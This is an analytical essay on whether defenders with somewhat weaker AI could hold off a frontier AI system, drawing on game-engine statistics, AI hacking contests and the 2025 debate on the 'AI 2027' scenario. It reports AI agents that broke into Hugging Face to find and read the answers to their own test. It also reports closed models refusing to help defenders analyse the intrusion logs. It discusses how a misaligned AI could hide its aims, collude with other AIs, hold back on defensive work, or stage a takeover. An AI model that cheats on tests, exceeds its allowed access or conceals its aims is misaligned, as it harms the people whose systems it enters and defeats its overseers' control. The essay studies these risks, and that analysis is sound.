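1 − (1 − 0.7^5)^10 = 0.84

| Chance at each step | One attempt at five steps | Ten independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 55% |
| 70% | 17% | 84% |
| 80% | 33% | 98% |

Adding steps protects the defender, but letting the attacker retry removes much of that protection. A defender could therefore gain a lot by penalizing each failed attempt, for example by detecting it and shutting the attacker out.

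Long chains also magnify small differences in reliability. Fogelson and colleagues give a formula for the number of independent steps that a system can complete with a given chance of success. It implies that a system with a 1% chance of failing at each step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps. A system with a 2% failure rate has about a 25% chance of completing that many, although the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

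### When one result affects the next

All this arithmetic assumes that results are independent, but in real conflicts they often aren't. Suppose the ten fronts all run the same software and have a 10% chance of sharing a fatal flaw. If the flaw is the only danger, the defender holds all ten fronts 90% of the time, instead of the 35% expected if each front had its own independent 10% risk. A shared flaw therefore helps a defender that must hold every front, but it hurts one that needs only a single backup to survive. If ten backups each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the attacker would destroy them all about once in ten billion attempts, compared with once in ten if they shared the flaw.

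Repeated attempts may also fail for the same reason each time. The 17% success rate in the five-step attack example could be an average over targets. If the attack always works on about one target in six and never works on the others, ten tries at the same target still succeed only 17% of the time. The true figure could be anywhere between 17% and the 84% for independent tries. Fogelson and colleagues mention a similar effect in AI benchmarks, where success rises more slowly with extra attempts if some questions are much harder than others.

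Both sides can also learn between attempts. A failed attack may show the defender which flaw to fix, or show the attacker what to try next.

The winner of an early battle may become stronger for the next. The engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled this during the First World War by assuming that each side destroys the other's forces at a rate proportional to its own numbers. *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare* (Vandenbroucke, 2024) applies a version of the model to whole wars. Suppose 100 units fight 80 of equal quality, with no reinforcements. The larger force wins with √(100² − 80²), or 60, units left. If the smaller side instead sends two groups of 40, one after the other, the larger force finishes with about 82.

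In Lanchester's model, doubling a side's numbers helps more than doubling the quality of each unit. Fighting strength is the number of units multiplied by the square root of their individual effectiveness. If AI systems fought this way, defenders would need twice as many copies as the attacker to match its strength if each of their copies were a quarter as effective. This would favour a coalition with weaker AI but more computers. However, the model does not include chance and assumes that every unit can keep finding targets, which may be unrealistic for computer intrusions or deception.

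Early wins can make a stronger side's victory more certain, but they can also give luck a larger role. If the winner of the first game gained enough to win all the others, the first game would decide a best-of-101 match. A side with a 60% chance of winning that game would then win the match 60% of the time, instead of the 98% expected if its chance stayed at 60% in every game.

People may also stop fighting before they run out of resources. Vandenbroucke distinguishes a military ending, when one side can no longer fight, from a political one, when casualties become unacceptable. A weaker defender might survive by inflicting more losses than the attacker will accept. That would help against a cautious attacker, but much less against an AI system that doesn't care about its losses.

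### Different returns to attack and defence

So far, equal resources have meant equal odds on each front unless one side had a built-in advantage. Jia and Skaperdas note that defenders typically have an advantage, though not always. A simple way to include it is to multiply the defender's odds by a constant, b:

odds of holding = b·(C_D/C_A)^m

C_D and C_A are the defender's and attacker's resources. If b is 9, a defender with equal resources wins 90% of the time. The attacker needs b^(1/m) times the defender's resources for an even chance of winning.

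| Defender's chance with equal resources | Attacker's lead for even odds, m = 0.55 | m = 1 | m = 1.25 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 7.4 times | 3 times | 2.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 54 times | 9 times | 5.8 times | 2.1 times |

The lead that defenders can tolerate therefore depends on both the defender's advantage and how decisive the contest is. The same advantage offsets a 54-fold lead in one kind of conflict but only a twofold lead in another.

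A defender also needs more resources on each front when it must hold more of them. With b = 9 and m = 1, it has an even chance of holding one front against an attacker with nine times its resources. To have an even chance of holding all of ten independent fronts, it would need about 1.5 times the attacker's resources on each.

A constant advantage still assumes that, as resources grow, attack and defence improve at the same rate. Jia and colleagues describe a more general formula with a separate function for each side, so attack and defence can have different exponents. They might differ if extra capability helps one system find flaws more than it helps another fix them.

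Suppose the odds are even when each side has one unit of resources. Attack has an exponent of 1.25 and defence an exponent of 0.55, borrowed from Hex and Connect Four purely for illustration. If both sides' resources grow tenfold, the attacker's odds become

10^1.25 / 10^0.55 = 5

The attacker now wins 83% of the time, although neither side has gained a lead in resources. To restore even odds, the defender would need about 187 units against the attacker's 10. If the exponents were swapped, the defender would need fewer than 3 units to match the attacker's 10.

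When the exponents differ, the odds depend on the level of capability as well as on a ratio such as "half as capable". A lead that defenders can tolerate today might become intolerable or harmless in a few years, even if the ratio stays the same. Contests between matched copies of an AI system, with one attacking and the other defending, could help measure the difference between the exponents, which engine matches cannot do.

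### Can cheap systems catch up?

Fogelson and colleagues examine a case in which the leading developer keeps increasing its spending while a competitor spends a smaller, constant amount. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, but the leader's effective compute grows faster. The competitor's system eventually catches up on some measures of performance but never on others.

If a measure has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test, the gap between two systems eventually shrinks to nothing because both approach the limit, though the leader gets there first. If a measure has no limit, the gap usually closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is effective training compute. In the board-game experiments, playing strength grows much faster, as a power of compute, so a system trained with less compute may never catch up. In a game like Hex, it could still catch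 up once both systems played perfectly.

A win rate against a fixed opponent has a limit, so Fogelson and colleagues conclude that cheap systems catch up on this measure. Their conclusion does not apply when a cheap system plays the frontier system, because the frontier system keeps improving.

A worked example shows the difference. In an illustration, Fogelson and colleagues assume that hardware and algorithms together multiply effective compute by about 3.8 each year, while the leader's extra spending multiplies its compute by a further 3. The example here also assumes that playing strength grows with the 0.55 power of compute, as in Connect Four, and that both systems start out equal in strength to a fixed opponent. It ignores draws.

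| Years later | Cheap system against the fixed opponent | Frontier system against the fixed opponent | Gap | Cheap system against the frontier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50% |
| 1 | 68% | 79% | 12 points | 35% |
| 2 | 81% | 94% | 12 points | 23% |
| 3 | 90% | 98% | 8 points | 14% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 points | 5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | Over 99.99% | Under 0.1 points | 0.2% |

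After five years, the cheap system wins only about one game in 20 against the frontier system, although it seems to have nearly caught up when tested against the fixed opponent. The gap in the fourth column widens before it narrows, which Fogelson and colleagues say is normal for measures with an upper limit. There may be a dangerous period before a cheap system catches up, even when it is certain to do so.

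Whether defenders can rely on cheap systems therefore depends on the job. If the job is to fix a known list of flaws in a program, performance has a limit, and a cheap system may eventually do as well as the best one. If the job is to keep outwitting an attacker that improves every year, a system that could defeat last year's attacker may still lose to this year's. Fogelson and colleagues cite adapting to active defenders as an example of a skill that might have no limit.

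A small difference in success per step can become a large one over a long chain of steps. A system that succeeds at 99% of steps seems almost as good as one that succeeds at 99.9%, but over 100 independent steps, the first completes them all 37% of the time and the second 90%. Although step scores cannot exceed 100%, each further reduction in errors allows a system to complete longer tasks, with no fixed limit on length. The better system can therefore keep its advantage even as step scores converge.

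The analysis also assumes that improvements in hardware and algorithms reach everyone. If the leader keeps some of its methods secret, the cheap system will catch up more slowly, even on measures with a limit. On the other hand, the second-best developer may spend more than the cheap system's fixed budget. If its effective compute grows as fast as the leader's, the ratio between them stays the same, and so does its chance of winning under the ratio form.

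## Contests in which AI systems attack and defend

Computer security, unlike board games, has an attacker and a defender, and AI systems have filled both roles in several competitions and experiments and in at least one serious real incident. There have been only dozens of these contests, far too few to measure win rates as precisely as for game engines, but they are the closest available evidence on conflict among AI systems.

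### The Cyber Grand Challenge

On 4 August 2016, the US military's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. It was the first hacking tournament with only machine competitors. Seven systems competed on a live network for nearly $4 million in prizes, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. The systems were much simpler than today's AI agents and followed preset policies for analysing the code they found.

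A referee gave every machine the same programs to run, many of them with hidden flaws. According to Computerworld, a machine could score by finding and patching the flaws on its own server, keeping its programs running well, or finding flaws on its opponents' servers. *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) explains that the referee checked whether patched software still worked and hadn't slowed down, so switching off a flawed program was no solution. The scoring also multiplied a machine's other points by its availability score, so a clumsy repair could lose a machine more points than the flaw it fixed.

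DARPA (2016) confirmed the first three places after an audit, and Communications of the ACM gives their scores:

| Machine | Score | Behind the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | – |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 3.0% |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 5.8% |

The winner led even the last-placed machine by less than 11%. If these scores were playing strengths, Mayhem's lead over Xandra would be about 5 Elo points, and the seven machines would be almost equal.

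But the scoring allowed an entrant to do well without doing anything. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) reports that one competitor simulated an entry that did nothing and concluded that such an entry would have finished third. If the simulation is right, at least four of the seven machines would have done better by never attacking or patching anything. Mayhem won despite being out of action for most of the final rounds.

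Doing nothing was an effective strategy partly because the attackers were weak. The machines exploited only 20 of the 87 flawed programs, according to *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017). The close scores are therefore poor evidence about how a slightly weaker defender would do against a capable attacker.

Mayhem then played against the best human teams at DEF CON, a hacker convention, and came last of 15. In chess, a machine had beaten the world champion almost twenty years earlier.

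### A much wider spread in 2025

DARPA's next competition of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in 2025. It used real open-source software, whereas the Cyber Grand Challenge had used simplified programs on an artificial computer architecture (*ATLANTIS*, 2025). The finalists' systems used language models heavily. They found and repaired flaws but did not attack each other, so the contest measured only part of what a defender needs.

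Together the finalists found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and patched about two-thirds of them, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026). They also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task, and the rules allowed no human help.

The seven finalists scored 392.8, 219.4, 210.7, 153.7, 135.9, 105.0 and 9.6 points. The winner scored almost 80% more than the runner-up, whereas Mayhem had led by 3%. The two competitions awarded points so differently that we can't infer from these margins that the best system in 2025 had a more decisive advantage.

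Reliability accounted for some of the spread in scores. *SoK* (2026), a review of the competition, reports that three teams had severe stability problems. One lost most of its patch points to a bug in how it submitted answers, and another failed without warning on every challenge from one project. The rules also scaled each team's points by its accuracy. For most teams, more than 75% of submitted patches were valid, but two teams had rates of only 32% and 23%, mainly because of bursts of bad submissions on a few challenges. Leela's losses on time in the TCEC final were also reliability failures.

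### The same model on both sides

In attack/defence hacking competitions, each team guards a vulnerable computer and tries to break into the other team's copy. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 such matches between teams of AI agents, using CAI (Cybersecurity AI), an open-source framework from Alias Robotics. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, and all four agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defenders had full administrative control of their own machine, while the attackers started with only the address of the other team's machine.

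Each match lasted 15 minutes. Teams earned up to 300 points for capturing "flags" (files that prove how far an attacker got) and up to 200 for keeping their own services running. Each match had two teams, so the experiment produced 46 attacks and 46 defences.

| Outcome | Number out of 46 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% | 17–43% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 40–68% |
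| Defender patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% | 14–38% |
| Defender did both, and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% | 8–28% |

When patching a single flaw counted as success, the defenders' success rate was almost twice the attackers', a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage disappeared when defenders also had to keep their services running. Under the strictest test, the defenders' rate was lower than the attackers', though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

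Attackers got into only 13 of the 46 machines, so a defender whose only aim was to keep the attacker out would have succeeded on the other 33, or 72%, often through no effort of its own. The 15.2% figure is lower because it excludes 26 of those 33 machines, where the defender failed the strictest test by patching nothing or because its services had gone down.

Of the 13 attackers that gained access, only six captured a first flag and one took full control of the machine. Balassone and colleagues think the 15-minute limit may have stopped some attacks that needed several steps.

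The most common result was a draw in which neither side captured anything and all services stayed up. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, about the same share as the chess model predicts for equal players when ν is 2. Balassone and colleagues attribute three of the other eleven to captured flags. But in two of those three, both teams captured the same kind of flag and the winner had better uptime, so uptime decided ten of the eleven.

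The defending agents often caused the damage themselves. They broke services by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the matches were not fully autonomous.

The results also show that 23 matches are weak evidence of a difference in strength. The second team won nine of the eleven decisive matches, although it used the same model and software as the first. With draws counted as half a win, it scored 65%, which corresponds to a lead of about 109 Elo points, larger than Stockfish's lead in any of its last ten TCEC finals. Two equal sides would split eleven decisive matches at least this unevenly about one time in 15. The experiment didn't randomise the order of the teams, so a hidden difference in conditions may also have contributed.

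Contests often use the same model to attack and defend. *RvB* (2026), which alternates rounds of attack and repair, used a version of Google's Gemini Flash for both sides. Such contests help compare the two roles, but they can't show how a defender would fare with a model a few months behind the attacker's.

### Unequal models

Very few experiments pit a stronger model against a weaker one, and none includes enough matches to fit a curve relating win rate to capability gap.

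*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes a small set of such matches. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each played alias1, a model from Alias Robotics, on ten purpose-built machines. Each match lasted 20 minutes, and each side had one attacking and one defending agent.

| Opponent of alias1 | Opponent's wins | Draws | Opponent's losses | Opponent's score | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
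| GPT-5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 60% | +70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 45% | −35 |

The gaps resemble those between top chess engines, but ten matches are too few to establish them. If two sides were equal, one or the other would still win at least four of six decisive matches over two-thirds of the time.

GPT-5 also had the better record against alias1, although it had solved fewer standard hacking puzzles. It solved 58% of an easier set, compared with alias1's 67%, and 28% of a harder set, compared with 31%. The difference might be luck, or playing a live opponent might need skills that the puzzles don't test.

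A further comparison used complete agent programs from different companies on two of the easiest machines. Programs built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3 lost every match, although Gemini had solved 54% of the easier puzzles, only slightly fewer than GPT-5. Both the models and the software around them differed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes a more relevant experiment. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks, and most ranges have no defender. In the experiment, an AI attacker went through several ranges and then repeated some of the exercises against an AI defender. The attacker captured between 41% and 100% of its targets without a defender, and between 0% and 55% with one.

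The two models tested as defenders were Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model when Anthropic released it in February 2026, and alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

| Exercise | No defender | Opus 4.6 defends | alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source test networks | Attacker took every flag in two networks | No flags taken in either, with the best strategy | Same as Opus 4.6 in both strategies tested |
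| Military intelligence network | 16 machines lost | None lost | Same as Opus 4.6 |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines lost | About 6 lost | 11 lost |

On the company network, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 and removed malicious software that Opus 4.6 had left in place. But it lost as many machines as were lost with no defender. It failed to replace compromised passwords and locked itself out of the system. On the military network, where the two models did equally well, existing security measures provided much of the defense.

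The smaller model was a very weak attacker, capturing no flags on the open-source networks and one out of 27 on another range. It would rank far below Opus 4.6 on a scale based on attacking skill, but it defended equally well in two of the three kinds of exercise. A single Elo gap between the two models would not show how they compare in each role.

Alias Robotics makes alias2-mini and employs several of the researchers, so it has an interest in showing that small models can defend well. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report the company-network failure plainly, and conclude that a defender's better knowledge of its own network doesn't make up for a weaker model when the defence requires active judgement.

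A defender might therefore manage with a weaker system if its work is mostly preparation, such as fixing known vulnerabilities before an attack. The weaker system is a bigger disadvantage once an attacker has broken in and the defender must choose the right response. This is only a hypothesis, since it rests on a few exercises and one small model.

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) tests unequal models in a simulation where AI agents guard a physical area against intruders. The intruders always use a low-cost model, while the defenders sometimes use a more capable one. The simulation therefore doesn't cover the case that worries people, in which the attackers have the better system.

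In 2025, researchers at MIT rated language models separately as guard and as opponent. They found that the gain from greater capability depended on the role and the task, as it would if attack and defence had different exponents.

All of these results will soon be out of date. In the CAIBench tests of 2025, the best model solved 46% of Cybench, the harder set of puzzles. Months later, Anthropic reported 93% for Opus 4.6, though under different conditions. Experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 can show how the definition of success changes the odds, but the odds may be quite different for models in late 2026.

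### How far behind the second-best systems are

In a real conflict, the gap would depend on which systems the defenders could use. Open-weight models are a natural choice because anyone can download and run them on their own computers, and nobody can withdraw them later. Several organisations have measured how far these models trail the best closed ones, which companies offer only through their own services.

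In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. The gap on its index, which combines many tests of general ability, was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag on hacking tasks seems to be somewhat longer. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and put them four to seven months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest figure, a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October.

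| Measurement | Type of ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The last two rows don't necessarily mean that the lag is growing again, because AISI and Epoch use different tests.

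AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from two kinds of task. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second result less because it used fewer cyber ranges. Still, a larger gap on the longer task is what we would expect if small differences in reliability add up over many steps.

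Lower prices could offset some of the lag. A full run on AISI's range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A defender could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. But more computation did not always help. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Longer searches similarly stopped helping the Hex programs.

Other tests suggest a wide gap between open-weight models and the best closed US models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the best closed US models. Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint test by the two governments' institutes. It still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, The Decoder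 reported.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of a gap in ability when progress is uneven. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. If the frontier jumps that far while open-weight models stay on their old path, defenders who were six months behind are now about thirteen months of ordinary progress behind. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps.

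These measurements mostly concern attack. Epoch's cyber index draws mainly on tests of how well a model turns a flaw into a working attack, and AISI's ranges have no active defenders. Neither measures how well a model that is six months behind can defend a network, and alias2-mini's results suggest that skill at attack and skill at defense can differ greatly.

### Early access for defenders

Defenders don't have to rely on open-weight models if frontier companies help them. According to PromptArmor, a security company, Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that give vetted security teams access to models with fewer restrictions. Models often refuse to help ordinary users with attack code, but defenders may need that help to test their own systems.

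Such a programme could put a defender almost level with the frontier, but only if it covers the newest models. PromptArmor notes that companies often offer less restricted access to only some of their models. The programme would also be a weak safeguard if the attacker were the frontier company itself, or an AI system that the company had lost control of, because the company could withdraw access or the attacker might interfere with it.

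Early access seems most useful for finding flaws before attackers do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos and signs that AI was finding flaws on a large scale. But finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the update reached users, for about $1,000 each. In that case, the delay in distributing the fix mattered more than the gap between models, because a model that was months behind could still threaten users who were waiting for the update.

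### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. According to OpenAI, the agents gained access to the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and searched for information that would let them cheat. Two models took part, but an unreleased advanced research model carried out most of the break-in, according to OpenAI's technical report.

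Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring system, which uses language models to pick out real threats from a large volume of routine alerts (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI's security team also noticed unusual activity on its side. By the time the two companies made contact, Hugging Face had stopped the agents on its systems and begun to reconstruct what they had done.

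The security team first tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face says that this took hours instead of the usual days.

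The intruders accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several of Hugging Face's credentials. The company found no sign that they had altered public models, datasets or applications, and confirmed that the software it distributes was clean. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data. It rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the compromised credentials.

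As in the hacking competitions, the result depends on how success is defined. The defence succeeded if the defender had to keep its public services intact and remove the intruder, but failed if it had to prevent every intrusion. The agents may also have achieved their goal, since *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they read the answers to the test.

The incident is at best an indirect test of whether defenders with a weaker system can hold off a frontier attacker. The attacker had a model more advanced than any on the market, and the defenders had GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that AISI placed four to seven months behind the public frontier. But it would be wrong to credit GLM-5.2 with the defence, because it did its work after the monitoring system had raised the alarm. Hugging Face didn't name the models that raised the alarm, and human staff took part throughout.

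Stopping the attackers' methods may not have required a frontier model either. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attack was new in its speed and autonomy, but that its individual moves were familiar. The agents spread through Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend, so faster human attention might have limited the damage more than a better model would have. Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

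The attacking agents were not bound by a usage policy, while the tools the defenders tried first refused to help. The software developer Simon Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is harming security. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, according to the security company Vectra AI. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own computers before an attack. A defender's effective lag depends on the best model that will do the job during an attack, which may be well behind the best model that exists.

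### A rejected contribution, and the limits of single cases

In August 2026, by contrast, the UK institute reported that a software project's maintainer, the person responsible for approving changes, had rejected malicious code that an AI agent submitted.

The maintainer had a much narrower task than Hugging Face, which had to defend many points. The malicious code needed approval before it could do harm, so the defence had only one point to watch and had time to check the code.

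The incident at Hugging Face shows that it is possible for AI agents to break into a well-resourced company without anyone telling them to, and for a company to catch them with the help of AI that isn't the most advanced. It also exposed the refusals, a weakness that no published contest between AI systems had tested.

Nobody can calculate a win rate from incidents, however, because the total number of attacks is unknown. Undetected attacks are never recorded, and many that fail early go unreported. Even if every attack were known, two successful defences out of two would be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 16%.

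The agents in the Hugging Face incident also had a fairly limited goal, which was to get the answers to a test, and their developer helped to investigate once it realised what had happened. An attacker that was trying to disable the company, or that nobody could switch off, would have been harder to defend against, and the July incident does not show how Hugging Face would have fared against one.

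## Whether defenders with somewhat weaker AI could hold off a frontier system

The engine results suggest a hopeful argument. If the second-best engine can hold its own against the best, perhaps people with slightly weaker AI could hold off a frontier system that turned on them. The argument needs four premises:

- A small gap in capability gives the stronger side only a modest edge.
- The defenders don't have to win, only to avoid losing.
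- The gap will stay small.
- The defenders start with far more resources.

Tournament results support the idea that a somewhat stronger engine has a modest edge, at least over a single game, and they show that the weaker side succeeds more often if it needs only to avoid defeat. Reckless scored 41% against Stockfish in the season 29 final but won or drew 59% of the games. Engine matches cannot show whether the gap between AI systems will stay small, and handicap matches give only a hint of how far extra resources would help in a real conflict.

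### How a conflict differs from a match

Tournament organisers make each engine play both sides of every opening, but an attacker has no reason to give the defender a turn with the better side. The engine Reckless survived far less often when it had the worse side, and a defender might always have the worse side.

An attacker can also choose whether to fight. Stockfish plays every scheduled game, so its win rate describes an average game. An AI system that could judge its chances and wait would attack only when they were good, so defenders would lose a larger share of the attacks that happened. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) also describes an impatient attacker, an AI that expects its developers to replace it within months and might try a "blitz" with little chance of success because it otherwise faces certain deletion. Defenders with a somewhat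 weaker system should do much better against that attacker.

Players of chess, Go and Hex can see the whole board, but defenders against an AI may not know that a contest has begun. In the slower kind of takeover that otto.barten and Martin describe, an AI hides its aims while companies and governments come to depend on it, gains control of factories, and strikes when it is ready. Secrecy can also help the defenders, since the AI may not know what they have prepared. But an AI running on a company's computers can probably hide its plans more easily than a country can hide its power stations.

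A draw ends a chess game, but an attacker that fails may try again. A defender with a 59% chance of surviving each attack would survive five independent attacks only 7% of the time. But a delay could be valuable if the defenders are catching up or can find the attacker and switch it off.

Stockfish lost 23 games in the season 29 final and still won the title, but people might not recover from even one decisive defeat by a hostile AI. The AI might not get a second chance either if its developers delete it after a failed attempt.

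### The 2025 exchange on *AI 2027*

In July 2025, several people who write about AI risk publicly debated whether the second-best AI could protect everyone else. The debate was about *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published that April. In its darker ending, a fictional US company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival to build superintelligent AI. OpenBrain's AI is misaligned, meaning its goals are not the ones its makers intended, but the company and the US government trust it. A system called Consensus-1 ends up in control. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, kills almost everyone, and sends drones after the survivors.

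In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

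Buterin estimated that better air quality could cut transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people immediately that they are infected by another factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these defences would reduce transmission 18-fold, which he thought was enough to stop any existing airborne disease, even measles. He aimed for a high chance that a biological attack would at least partly fail, which he thought would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. He did not expect humans to win a biological war cleanly.

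For this to work, local authorities must run physical security without answering to Consensus-1. Consensus-1 must also be unable to hack every country's defences at once, or to control information so completely that nobody wants to build them. Buterin admits he is more optimistic about computer security than most experts. He accepts that an attacker with the only good bug-finding AI would find many flaws, but argues that software developers with similar tools could remove them before release. He wants people to have their own AI, only slightly weaker than the persuader's, to help them resist persuasion.

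Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could prepare in time to defeat any one method of attack, including biological weapons. But he thought a six-month lead for the attacker was probably too long for the defenders to overcome. The stronger AI might think of an attack the defenders hadn't considered, or sabotage their countermeasures.

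Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several US companies stayed within three months of the frontier even while AI was rapidly speeding up AI research. At least one of them would also need an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably does what people intend. But he expects the extra work of alignment to set a company back by more than three months, which would put it outside that range.

A six-month delay seemed fine to Tom Davidson, another participant, because an AI takeover and the spread of new physical infrastructure would both take years. He saw this as a reason to feel better about a world in which only one company solves alignment, and to oppose merging all the companies into a single project.

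Davidson's reply depends on how long each side needs to prepare. Suppose an attacker needs three years to build the factories and robots for a takeover, and the defenders start six months later. The defenders will be ready in time if their defences take less than two and a half years to build. But if the attacker can do enough damage by hacking alone, it doesn't need the factories or robots, and the defenders' six-month delay could be fatal.

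Kokotajlo also doubted that surviving the first strike would be enough. By that point in the scenario, Consensus-1 has a huge force of robots and drones built in the US and China. France would still have to beat that army even if no AI could hack its power grid.

### Whose side the other AIs are on

Abram Demski questioned whether the second-best AI would help the defenders. In *AI 2027* the best AIs are all allies, and people would depend on them to invent the defences. The AIs could fail to produce a crucial defence, or produce a poor version of it. Demski thought even hundreds of AI companies might not solve this problem, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

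Lukas Finnveden added that several misaligned superintelligences would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Chess has no equivalent, since a player cannot join the opponent's side during a game. If the leading AIs did join forces, the relevant lag would be between them and the best system still loyal to the defenders.

Davidson asked why the AIs would make deals only with each other. A single defector could expose the rest, and people could offer it a reward backed by the law. AIs planning to seize power by lying and breaking the law would find it harder to trust each other's promises. Finnveden favoured trying to make deals with AIs, but he thought it less than 50% likely that people would make a credible offer of a large share of all future resources, even if that would prevent a takeover. He also expected that, at some level of AI ability,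 people would be unable to judge which side was telling the truth.

Davidson suggested a way to catch an AI that was holding back. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive technologies and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts listed a great idea that the AI had left out, the company would have some evidence of misalignment and could train the AI to stop holding back.

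Kokotajlo was doubtful, and compared the company's staff with members of the public who worry about OpenAI gaining too much power. If outside experts listed the ten best safeguards and OpenAI adopted none of them, people still would not agree that this proved bad intent. Finnveden thought the test would have a substantial effect if the whole company supported it. Kokotajlo conceded this, but he had been imagining a company where the leaders trusted their AI and only a few employees were suspicious.

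Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of efforts to build superintelligence, objected to the general hope that defensive AI would stay ahead, though he had not yet read Buterin's essay. He asked why, if defensive AI normally stayed ahead, nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. He added that even Covid-19 had not led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone to invest heavily in defences before a disaster.

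The intrusion at Hugging Face a year later gives mixed evidence on this. The company already had AI monitoring, but it learned only while responding that the closed models would refuse its requests.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario in which the misaligned AIs fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the defences, because nobody would have the technical ability until 2028, when OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining them. Both agreed that defenders would have a better chance if superintelligence took longer to arrive.

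### What a lag might be worth in games

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about a six-month lag without a way to convert it into a chance of winning. Nobody has the data to do that for real conflicts, but the Hex results can illustrate the conversion.

Suppose the frontier system's effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power, grows 15-fold each year. Suppose also that the defenders' system is as good as the frontier system was L months ago, and that the odds depend on effective compute as they did on training compute in Hex, with an exponent of 1.25. The frontier system's odds of winning a game without draws are then

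odds = 15^(1.25·L/12)

The frontier system wins about 70% of games when the defenders' system lags by three months, 76% when it lags by four, and 84% when it lags by six.

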